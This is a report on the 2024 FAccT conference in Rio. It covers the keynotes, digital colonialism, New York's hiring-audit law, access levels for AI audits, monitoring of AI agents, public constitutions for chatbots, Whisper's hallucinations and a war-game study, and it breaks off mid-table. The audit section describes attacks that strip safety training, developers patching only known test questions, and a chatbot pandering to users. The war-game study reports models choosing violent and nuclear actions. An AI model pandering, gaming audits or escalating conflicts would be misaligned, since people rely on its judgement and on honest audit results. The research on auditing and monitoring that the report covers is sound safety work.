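# FAccT 2024 in Rio de Janeiro: the ACM fairness conference's first edition in Latin America

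## The conference, its move to Rio and its keynotes

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic meeting on the social effects of computing systems. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the society of computing professionals, sponsors it and must approve each edition. The seventh edition met in Rio de Janeiro from 3 to 6 June 2024 and was the first in Latin America. Its papers include a test of whether a chatbot marks down disabled job applicants and a study of how officials use software that scores defendants before trial.

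Dudy, Simson and Long (2026), in *Taking Stock at FAccT*, trace FAccT to a workshop series called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, which from 2014 met alongside the large conferences on machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules). It became a separate conference in 2018 and was called FAT* until 2020. The workshops were about fairness in machine-learning models, but the conference has since widened its scope to law, philosophy and the governance of "sociotechnical" systems, meaning software plus the people and institutions around it. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who counts himself among its creators, described the aim in a 2025 keynote abstract as "a space for rigorous critique, deep interdisciplinarity, and structural honesty" (Brown University, 2025).

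FAccT accepts research from computer science, statistics, law, the social sciences, the humanities and policy, and ACM FAccT's *List of accepted papers* for 2024 includes all of these fields. One paper presents a new method for making rankings fair to groups. Another examines who gets to use evidence of bias in a predictive policing tool, and for what ends.

The first six editions met in New York, Atlanta, Barcelona, online (in 2021, during the pandemic), Seoul and Chicago. Three of the five host cities were in the United States, and none was in Latin America or Africa. Dudy and colleagues cite earlier studies of FAccT's geographic biases and of the gap between its stated ambitions and its practice. The report *Blooming in Muddy Waters* (Tafesse, Young and colleagues, October 2023) documented the obstacles that Black, Indigenous and other scholars of colour face at AI ethics conferences,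 and included a chapter on where those conferences meet. Meg Young, one of its co-authors, was a general chair of the Rio edition eight months later.

### How papers and sessions get in

FAccT chooses its papers the way computer science conferences do. Authors submit a complete paper with their names removed, and the version in the proceedings is the publication. In many other fields, a scholar sends a conference a short abstract, gives a talk, and publishes the full article in a journal a year or two later. The 2025 program chairs, who were in charge of the papers, acknowledge in ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* (2025) that FAccT's style of review is less common in the other disciplines it wants to attract. They wrote detailed guides for authors and reviewers partly for that reason.

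Authors tag a paper with one or more "focus areas", and reviewers bid for papers in the areas they know. After the reviewers write their reviews, the authors respond in a rebuttal, and the reviewers discuss the paper and revise their reviews. An area chair, a more senior reader who oversees the paper's reviewers, then writes a summary and recommends a decision. The program chairs make the final decision. In 2025 they followed the review team's recommendation when it was unanimous, and at least one program chair went through the file for each of the 150 papers on which the team disagreed.

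FAccT introduced a rebuttal in 2024, the year of the Rio conference, and gave authors 48 hours for it. The 2025 chairs extended it to six days. They were also unhappy with the focus areas, because more than half of the 2025 papers carried the tag "evaluations and evaluation practices", which made the tag nearly useless for finding suitable reviewers. Finding them matters more at FAccT than at a narrower conference, since a good legal paper can easily go to a reviewer who has never read one.

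Authors submitted 725 papers to the 2024 conference, and the chairs accepted 24.1% of them, or about 175. In 2025, when the conference met in Athens, submissions rose to 812 and the acceptance rate to 26.8%. A few accepted papers each year are "non-archival", which means that the authors present the work but the proceedings include only an abstract, so the full text can still be published in a journal. One of the non-archival papers in Rio was on whether American law requires companies to look for less discriminatory algorithms.

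Alongside the papers, the conference has a track called CRAFT ("Critiquing and Rethinking Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency"), made up of workshops, panels, art exhibits and other sessions. People without an academic post can propose a session. The 2024 call for proposals invited community organisers, journalists, activists, artists and public sector workers, as well as "people directly impacted by such systems", and listed criticism of FAccT itself as a suitable theme (ACM FAccT, 2024). Proposers had to describe their session in about 500 words. The CRAFT chairs chose the sessions in consultation with the organising committee, and one criterion was whether a session would bring in views seldom heard in the main track.

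The organisers also adapted CRAFT to the setting more openly than any other part of the programme, asking for proposals "rooted in" Latin America. Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, led a session on auditing governments' use of AI in the region. Legal and policy scholars from several Latin American universities asked whether the region's public registers of government algorithms increase transparency. A session on feminist AI in Latin America had organisers from Brazil and Ecuador.

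### The Rio edition

The conference took place at the Othon Palace Hotel on Avenida Atlântica, which runs along Copacabana beach. Its three general chairs were Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a Chilean computer scientist known for his work on web search; Fabro Steibel, who runs the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio; and Young, of the New York research institute Data & Society (ACM FAccT, 2024). More than five hundred people attended, according to Computer Says Maybe (2024), a technology podcast that devoted a series to the conference.

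Technology companies also supported and took part in the conference. Microsoft (2024) announced its support and listed Alexandra Olteanu as a program chair. Researchers from Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon wrote accepted papers, some of them about failings in the kinds of products their employers sell.

Up to five sessions ran at once, in rooms named after Rio beaches and districts. Some papers dealt with Brazil. One team tested methods for detecting gender bias in Brazilian court decisions, and another examined how little online platforms' transparency tools reveal about political and commercial advertising in the country. Six papers won best paper awards: *Algorithmic Pluralism*, on equal opportunity when algorithms control access to jobs and other goods; *Auditing Work*, on New York City's audits of hiring software; and *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, on how technology workers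 learn about ethics at work. The others were *Real Risks of Fake Data*, on artificially generated training data; *Akal Badi ya Bias*, on gender bias in Hindi language technology; and *Recommend Me?*, on designing fairness measures with the people whose work a recommendation system ranks.

### The keynotes

The programme had five keynote slots, which are very unevenly documented. Nguyen's full text is public, while the record of Gangadharan's talk is a one-sentence summary by Nguyen. For the other three, the schedule that ACM FAccT posted gives names but no abstracts, so it is evidence of who was due to speak but not of what they argued. The schedule is also slightly rough, with two different blocks of sessions listed for the same hours on the first afternoon, so it may predate late changes.

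Virgilio Almeida opened the first day. He is a computer scientist at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, one of Brazil's large public universities, and previously ran the federal government's information technology policy. The schedule lists no title for his talk.

Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who studies media and communications at the London School of Economics, spoke on the second morning. According to Nguyen (2024), in *The Great Doing*, she discussed the state of surveillance technologies, warned that building more technology could help undo many of society's norms, and urged people to intervene further "upstream", nearer to where the harm starts. Nguyen called the talk "the great undoing" and based the title of the next day's keynote on that phrase. Nguyen's summary is a friendly colleague's paraphrase and leaves out any evidence Gangadharan used, but the two talks evidently shared the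 idea that it is too late to act once a finished product is in people's hands.

The third session that afternoon was a roundtable on digital colonialism with Joaquim Melo, Nina da Hora and Alexsandro Mesquita. Da Hora, a Brazilian computer scientist and activist, also led a CRAFT session with Joana Varon and Annette Zimmermann on resisting the ideology of Silicon Valley and "decolonizing our imaginaries of the future". The conference schedule doesn't include affiliations for Melo and Mesquita or a summary of what the three said at the roundtable, but there is published work on digital colonialism.

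### What "digital colonialism" means

Digital colonialism is a term for the power that companies and institutions in rich countries, above all the United States, hold over digital life in the rest of the world. People who use the term see this power as similar to colonial rule. A session announcement from the University of Virginia links it to the dominance of the Global North, the world's wealthier countries, in digital spaces. In Brazil, the sociologist Deivison Faustino and the historian Walter Lippold have written a book on it that draws on Frantz Fanon, the anticolonial writer of the Algerian war of independence. The Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 6* (2026), an interview with Faustino, presents the concept as a response to the deep reach of North American platforms across the world. Magallanes Blanco, Couldry and colleagues observed in *Decolonizing Data, One Language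 at a Time* (2023) that the idea was gaining ground among scholars and activists. Their text was published with translations into Spanish and Kiswahili.

The simplest argument for the term is about ownership. Colonial powers took raw materials out of a territory, processed them at home and sold the goods back. On this view, data is now the raw material. A company collects it from users in Brazil or Kenya, turns it into advertising or AI products elsewhere, and keeps most of the profit. Because the company owns the products, it also sets the rules. Staff at a distant headquarters decide which posts stay up and which languages a product handles well, and the people affected have little say.

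In *Resisting Epistemic Colonialisms*, Beatrys, Omapang and colleagues (2025) make the more radical argument that the engineers who developed the internet's technologies worked with a settler colonial logic, that of newcomers who take over a land and push its inhabitants aside. They extend the argument to the analytical engines of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century English inventor, which they regard as the foundation of modern computing.

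The two versions call for different remedies. If the problem is ownership, a Brazilian search engine on Brazilian servers, under Brazilian law, would solve much of it. But if the problem is how engineers originally conceived computing, a locally owned copy of the same machine would reproduce it. The second claim is much harder to establish, because it requires showing that the intentions behind a design from the 1830s still shape what a phone does today.

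There are obvious objections to the word "colonialism". These services did not come to Brazil by conquest, and Brazilians signed up for them themselves. Brazil also has a parliament and courts that can regulate and fine foreign companies, which no colony had. Defenders of the word can answer that signing up is weak consent when a person's employer, school and family are all on the same platform. That is just as true in Ohio, though, where people call it monopoly. "Colonialism" adds a point about political voice, since users in Recife, unlike those in Ohio, cannot vote for the legislators who oversee the company. That looks like the strongest part of the case, and it holds up even for a reader who finds the historical parallel overdrawn.

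Some doubts come from inside the same circles. DigiLabour's *Limits of Decolonial Debate in Internet Studies*, a debate announcement, raises the questions of whether the colonisers have co-opted the decolonial approach "as a brand" and why institutions of the Global North play such an outsized part in it. Both questions apply fairly directly to FAccT, since an American professional society sponsored the Rio roundtable and the conference's working language is English.

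### The community keynote and the Federal Trade Commission

Polinho Mota gave the fourth keynote, labelled "Community Keynote". Mota grew up in Manaus, in the Brazilian Amazon, and according to RioMarket's *Paulo Polinho Mota* is data coordinator at data_labe and a doctoral student in epidemiology and population data science at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The organisation data_labe works on data about gender, race and territory. It started in 2015 as a project of Observatório de Favelas, a long-established group in Maré, a large complex of favelas (poor, self-built neighbourhoods) in the north of Rio. Mota also co-wrote the 2025 text that traces computing's colonial logic back to Babbage, but it would be a guess to assume the keynote made the same argument.

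Stephanie Nguyen, chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), gave the last keynote. The FTC protects consumers and polices unfair competition. Nguyen had founded its Office of Technology, a team of about a dozen software engineers, data journalists and other specialists who help the agency's lawyers investigate companies. She spoke for herself, not for the commission.

Nguyen spoke about transparency, which she argued achieves little without accountability. Her main example was "notice and choice", the approach to privacy in which a company publishes its terms and treats a user's click as agreement. She had spent years designing such screens herself. They give users a mass of detail they cannot understand and an illusion of control. In her view the approach backfired, because companies felt free to collect more data once they had disclosed the collection. She compared transparency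 to stripping the paint off a ship and finding that the hull is corroding, which does not stop the ship from sinking.

The focus should therefore be on how a company makes its money. A firm whose power comes from data will design its advertisements, sign-up pages and default settings to get more of it, and a new privacy notice will not change that. Nguyen credited this principle to Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, and described how her team applied it.

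The AI chatbot that a consumer sees depends on specialised chips, on computing power rented from cloud providers, and often on investment from those same providers. Companies had told the FTC that cloud providers charge customers to move their data elsewhere, which discourages switching. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their AI partnerships, using its legal power to study an industry through non-public documents.

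The next cases involve middlemen. Two online health services, GoodRx and BetterHelp, allegedly shared users' health data through tracking pixels, invisible bits of code on a web page that send out data on what a visitor does. InMarket, a data broker, sorted people into nearly 2,000 audience lists, with labels such as "Christian church goers" and "wealthy and not healthy". Landlords used shared software to set rents, and the FTC and the Department of Justice told a court that using an algorithm to fix prices still counts as price fixing.

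The remedies were probably the most useful part of the talk for an audience of researchers. The FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour, as shoplifters, and barred it from using the technology for surveillance for five years. It made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the photos it had kept improperly and the models it had trained on them. By Nguyen's count, the agency had since brought nearly a dozen cases that required companies to delete algorithms. Deletion changes the incentive because, unlike a fine, it takes away what the company gained. Nguyen gave no evidence on whether it has changed how other companies behave. The Rite Aid and Everalbum orders came from settlements, so no court ruled on the allegations.

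Nguyen was less categorical about newer questions. AI models whose makers release the "weights", the numbers that determine how a model behaves, could help small firms compete with large ones, but they also make it easier to run scams and produce sexual images of people without their consent. Companies often cite privacy as a reason not to let their products work with a rival's. She thought this was sometimes fair and sometimes a pretext.

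Speaking a day after the roundtable, Nguyen described how a government might restrain some of the companies that people have in mind when they talk about digital colonialism. But every enforcement case she cited was American, and she told the audience in Rio that her office's bottom line was protecting the American public, its workers and its businesses. Any benefit to people in Brazil from an order against Amazon, for example, would be a side effect.

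Nguyen wanted help from the people in the room. Some outside experts had been baffled by the FTC's requests for public comment, including the size limit on uploaded files, and had wondered whether responding was worth their time. Nguyen encouraged them to keep responding and pointed them to a list of research questions her office had published the month before, on subjects such as AI-enabled fraud and algorithmic pricing. She predicted that the work would go on "regardless of who is in the building". She left the agency in 2025, according to *Stephanie Nguyen*, her profile at Columbia University's Center for Law and the Economy.

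## Papers on auditing and governing AI

Two of the Rio papers studied New York City's Local Law 144, a test case in Nguyen's own country for her argument that transparency achieves little without accountability. The law requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission and publish yearly bias audits. An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system against a stated standard, by its maker or by an outsider. The law took effect in July 2023 and was the first by any government to require such audits of commercial software.

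### New York's law on hiring software

The law requires employers to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether the tool's results differ by sex and race, and to post the findings on their website. Employers must also tell applicants that software will assess them.

The audit uses simple arithmetic. Suppose a program screens 200 men and 100 women, and passes 100 of the men and 36 of the women on to an interview. The men's selection rate is 50% and the women's is 36%. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one to get an "impact ratio" of 0.72. A ratio of 1 means that both groups advance at the same rate. If the tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor must then repeat the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex.

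By convention, American regulators treat a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. This is the "four-fifths rule", and the tool in the example would fail it. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.72, keep using the tool and comply fully with the city's law. The convention has its own critics, and the programme that ACM FAccT published for Rio includes a paper by Elizabeth Anne Watkins and Jiahao Chen called *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*. (Disparate impact is the legal term for a practice that disadvantages one group, whatever the employer intended.)

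Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, tried to measure how many employers had complied. They trained 155 students at Cornell University to search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The team chose 391 employers at random from a pool of 511. Most of the pool came from a careers-office list of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates, to which the team added the country's top 100 internship providers and the employers from its own pilot search. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to half an hour per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers for corrections.

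The team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with open jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. These counts probably overstate how often employers in general publish audits. The pilot search had looked specifically for published audits and found 14 employers with one. The team added those employers to the pool and then drew about three quarters of it, so it probably already knew about ten or so of the 18 audits.

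Nobody can know whether the 95% of these employers with no audit on their websites were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human's conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether its own use fits that description, so two firms can rent the same program and only one of them has to audit it. An employer with no posted audit may not use such software, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, may have posted the report somewhere the students couldn't find it, or may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and kept it private. A missing notice may have gone to applicants by email, which the law allows. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell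 whether an employer is complying. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law did not apply to them.

The published audits look suspiciously good, with only 9 of their 386 impact ratios under 0.8. Selective publication seems a better explanation than New York's hiring software being that fair. Auditors said that many of the tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The clients' lawyers may well have advised this. By the researchers' calculation, the city's fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a bad ratio on a public website is evidence for a federal discrimination case that could cost far more. The city's rules also let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which removed a fifth of the ratios, most of them for Indigenous groups.

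The testimony from auditors comes from a companion study, *Auditing Work*, which won one of the best paper awards. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts and practitioners between July 2023 and January 2024. Some carried out audits, while others prepared companies for them or gave legal advice. Most liked the law's aims but thought it worked badly, and one called it "the first pancake", the one that always comes out wrong.

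The auditors' biggest practical problem was getting data. The law applies to the employer, but the vendor that built the tool often has the data and has no duty to hand it over. Vendors worried about exposing proprietary systems, and non-disclosure agreements with their customers also limited what they could share. Some employers had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity, and argued that they therefore couldn't be biased. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, but interviewees said it happened anyway, often using applicants' names. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Another interviewee said the rules on choosing a sample were so loose that a dishonest auditor could easily pick rows that gave "stellar results".

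The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some sold advice to the companies they audited, although American law strictly limits this for financial auditors. Some employers let another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

Groves and colleagues recommend placing duties on vendors as well as employers, keeping all audits in one public register, and certifying auditors and giving them better access to data. These proposals are sensible, but many of the interviewees sell audits and would gain from a stronger mandate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, the British research body where Groves works, concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since neither study measured who got hired. The law also had some modest positive effects. One employer told Wright and colleagues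 that it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York, and auditors said the process had made some companies document their systems for the first time.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected and analysed the audits produced under the law. Such a study can examine the published statistics closely, but it can't include audits that employers didn't publish.

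In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller audited the city department responsible for enforcing the law. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's compliance reviews. Complaints are important because the law gives the department no power to look for violations itself. At the time of the Rio conference, Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints. DLA Piper expects stricter enforcement, which might expose employers who ignore the law, but an employer could still declare its own software out of scope.

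### What outside auditors need to see

New York's auditors struggled to get even the records of who had advanced and who hadn't. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, asked how much of the system itself an auditor needs to see, mainly with large AI models in mind. They distinguish these levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
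|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send inputs and see outputs | Standard tests; attempts to provoke bad behaviour by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output | Better-aimed attempts to provoke failures |
| De facto white-box | Can run any analysis on the model, but cannot copy it | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| White-box | The model's weights and internal computations | Efficient searches for failures; study of the model's workings; further training |
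| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation, internal test results | Tracing a fault to its source; judging the developer's decisions |

Black-box testing can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because no auditor can try every input. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct only those answers and leave the underlying problem alone. Even if the developer hasn't done this, a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, which is a fair criticism of the New York audits too.

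With white-box access, an auditor can calculate how each small change to an input would push the model towards failure, instead of guessing. Researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, leading closed models of 2023, by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones. The auditor can also give the model a little extra training to find dangerous abilities that the developer has suppressed but not removed. Experiments at the time had shown that a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training.

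The case for studying a model's internals is more speculative. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Black-box tests can only provide examples in which it doesn't. Finding no trace inside the model of whether the user was liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence against pandering. That result would be rare, since a capable model will usually contain a representation of what a user has just told it. The auditor would then have to work out whether the model acts on the information, which is harder. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the methods were imperfect and that nobody had yet scaled them to a thorough analysis of a large model.

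Developers object that outsiders could leak their models or trade secrets. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can study a model without taking it away. They could run their analyses remotely on the developer's own servers, or work on site in a secure room. Designing a remote connection that is both flexible and secure was still an open research problem, but the International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities on terms similar to the on-site option. Contracts and law would address the remaining risks, as they do in finance, where auditors sign confidentiality clauses and answer to regulators for conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly try to hire them.

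In January 2024 developers had little reason to agree to any of this. AI audits had no widely accepted norms, and the known outside audits of leading models were voluntary and essentially black-box. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code.

A few months after Rio, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as the necessary minimum, partly because it carries fewer risks than deeper access. It disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it seems to, because they do not demand white-box access for every audit. They want access to increase with the level of scrutiny, and they want auditors to disclose what access they had. Sending matched applications to a hiring tool may be enough to test whether it favours men, but black-box access probably isn't enough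 to tell whether a model has a dangerous ability that its developer has trained it not to show.

### Keeping track of AI agents

Even a deep audit can't anticipate everything that people will do with a system after its release. This is a particular problem for AI agents, which use tools to pursue a goal through many steps with little human direction. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example close to the New York cases, an agent that screens résumés, interviews candidates, makes the hiring decision and then reviews how its own hires have performed. Any bias could become entrenched over years, and might be noticeable only in combined data from many companies. Agents at the time sometimes failed at simple tasks, so the paper was largely about the future.

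"Visibility into AI Agents" assesses three measures. The first, an agent identifier, shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a watermark on an image or a line of code attached to a request to a bank. It could also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's developer, user, permissions and safety test results. If an agent were running a financial scam, a regulator could use the identifier to find the company operating it and have the agent shut down.

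In real-time monitoring, software checks an AI agent's activity as it happens and can stop it. This works best for clear violations, such as leaking sensitive data or exceeding a spending limit. For example, the operator might pause an unusually large purchase until the user approves it. The operator doesn't have to store anything, which matters to business customers with confidential information.

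Activity logs record what an agent received and did. Investigators can use them to reconstruct an incident or find harms that build up slowly, so the operator may have to keep them long after the agent has stopped running.

All of this seriously reduces privacy. If someone hands their shopping, correspondence and finances over to an agent, a log of the agent's activity is more or less a log of that person's life. The activity is also easier to monitor than the person would be, because it all passes through one company, and a government could demand the log. Chan and colleagues suggest collecting more detail only where the risk is higher, and giving investigators summaries or anonymised records unless they can show a need for names.

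The measures could also concentrate power. Some people will run agents on their own or rented computers, outside any operator's supervision. To reach these agents, cloud companies could require large customers to prove that they monitor them, and banks and websites could turn away agents without an approved identifier. But a handful of cloud companies dominate the market, so this would give them a view of much of society. Users would come under pressure to choose an agent from an approved company, even if it logged too much or didn't work well in their language. Chan and colleagues therefore prefer to start with voluntary standards and free tools for issuing identifiers, modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. They do not call for any of the measures to be adopted immediately.

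In 2024, software for building agents already logged certain actions, and some cloud companies monitored the use of their language models for abuse. Agent identifiers look harder to introduce, because they're only useful if many companies agree to issue and recognise them. In January 2025, *Governing AI Agents* still described visibility into agents as limited, partly because agents operate too fast and on too large a scale for traditional monitoring. It also points out that developers can design an agent to record everything it does, which is an advantage over human employees.

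### Asking the public to write a chatbot's rules

Audits and monitoring check a system against rules that somebody else has chosen. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public choose some of those rules. The team came from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. They built on Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, in which developers write a list of principles, known as a constitution, and the model learns to prefer answers that fit them.

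The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never come across generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements. They removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training couldn't achieve, which left 275 statements.

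To choose among these, the team did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. A statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the second:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. One with 95% and 30% scores 0.285, although it would win a majority vote if the groups were the same size. The team set the cut-off so that the public constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. It then reworded the statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

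The two constitutions shared about half their concepts. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. The team then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

The public model and Anthropic's were nearly equal in general ability, scoring 72.3% and 72.4% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when the given information can't settle a question, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It was also more willing to explain that the moon landing was real, a question Anthropic's model refused to answer.

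The safety results are harder to interpret. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, the public model scored 0 and the other model 22. The paper calls this gap only just significant, and its abstract treats the two models as equivalent. The results table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse their meaning. The models belong to the generation of Claude Instant 1.2, from 2023, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

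A bigger gap is that the researchers never directly measured whether the public model obeyed its constitution. They could only show that its behaviour differed in ways that fitted the constitution. *C3AI* (February 2025), a paper on writing and evaluating such constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained in this way follows a specific principle. The participants, who were all American, also voted without any discussion, and nobody asked them what the model should do when two principles conflict.

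*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as a step towards more democratic AI, but criticizes it as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection because neither opinion group could impose a statement that the other strongly disliked. But with only two groups, a 5% minority spread across both would have almost no effect on the score. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that their process gave the public no say in how an AI company is run, and they worry that it could distract from that question.

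## Papers on the harms of generative AI and language technology

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a popular transcription system sometimes added whole sentences that nobody had said when it transcribed people with a speech impairment. A hiring tool that transcribes video interviews and scores the text could pass New York's bias audits even if it transcribed such speech badly, because the audits compare job applicants by sex and race but not by disability.

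### Whisper's invented sentences

The system is Whisper, which OpenAI released in September 2022. The researchers tested it on English-language interviews from an archive called AphasiaBank. Some of the 437 speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the rest were a control group. The speakers talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales such as Cinderella. The archive also supplied human-written transcripts. The team cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 clips, each about a sentence long and ten seconds on average.

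To find hallucinations, meaning text with no basis in the audio, the team ran every clip through Whisper twice in April and May 2023. Accurate text usually stayed the same between runs, while hallucinated text changed. The researchers used software to pick out clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked these clips by hand. In one clip, the speaker says only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this more or less correctly both times, but added text about softened butter in a mixing bowl on one run and sticks dipped in egg wash on the other.

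The team confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips (1.4%), counting a clip if either run produced one. Across both runs, 312 of 26,280 transcripts (1.2%) contained invented text. At that rate, transcribing 10,000 similar clips once each would produce about 119 hallucinations, or roughly four per hour of audio. The true rate was probably higher, because the method misses any invention that came out the same way in both runs.

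The researchers classed 38% of the hallucinated transcripts, or about 45 of the 119, as harmful. Some contained invented violence, such as a "blood-soaked stroller" in a story about rescuing a cat. Others contained made-up names, family relationships or illnesses, thanks to viewers for watching, or a web address. The researchers judged harm from the text and did not trace any case in which a false transcript hurt someone.

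Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of the clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. When Koenecke and colleagues compared speakers of similar age, sex, race and education, the gap widened slightly, to 1.8% against 1.1%. They suspect that pauses cause the gap, because 41% of the average clip from speakers with aphasia contained no speech, compared with 15% in the control group. Pauses are probably only part of the explanation, because among speakers with aphasia, the clips that produced hallucinations contained only slightly more silence or noise than the others (42.4% against 40.6%).

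OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023, and when the team reran the 187 problem clips in December, only 12 still produced hallucinations. But Whisper is also free to download, and a copy on a company's own computers doesn't update automatically. Fortune (2024) reported that people had downloaded one version 4.2 million times in a month, and that developers had built Whisper into products including call centre systems and voice assistants.

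The paper's weakest claim is that hallucination was "an OpenAI-specific concern". Speech systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 clips. But the team had selected those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the test would have missed a rival's failures on other clips. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) contradicts the claim, reporting that three speech systems from other developers wrote text for 25% to 29% of files that contained only noise.

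Much of the later research uses audio without speech, because any text in the transcript is then a hallucination. Barański and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that one recent version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of Barański and colleagues' inputs. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same version on a different set of sounds. These rates depend heavily on the choice of noise and can't be compared with the 1.4% for ordinary interviews.

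Aparin and colleagues cut their figure to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals as it ran, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 80% with no loss of accuracy. So the fault is largely fixable, at least for silence and noise, but only where someone installs the fix. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) adds that developers train newer speech systems on Whisper's transcripts, which could pass the fault on. This doesn't seem to happen every time, since *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that one such system hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

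The disadvantage for speakers with aphasia seems more persistent. The same team tested six popular systems in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) and found that all of them performed worse for these speakers than for a control group.

### Language models in war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) uses a war game to test how language models act without human supervision. A 1% error rate that may be tolerable in a call centre would be much harder to accept in a military headquarters, and the US Department of Defense was already testing five language models on planning for a simulated conflict in 2023.

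Each game simulated 14 days among eight imaginary nations named after colours. The researchers adapted each nation's short history and goals from real countries, and some nations aimed to change the world order and others to keep it. The same language model controlled all eight nations in a game. Each day it wrote private reasoning for each nation and then chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements and disarmament to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes. Another model summarised the consequences for the next day. The team ran ten games per model from each of three starting points: peace, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

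To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave each a score:

score = 2^x − 4, where x runs from 1 to 6

De-escalation scores −2, an ordinary diplomatic act 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and nuclear attack 60. A nation's daily score is the sum for everything it did, so it would take 30 peaceful gestures to cancel out one nuclear strike. These were the results for the games that began at peace:

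| Model | Violent, non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average daily score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 9.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

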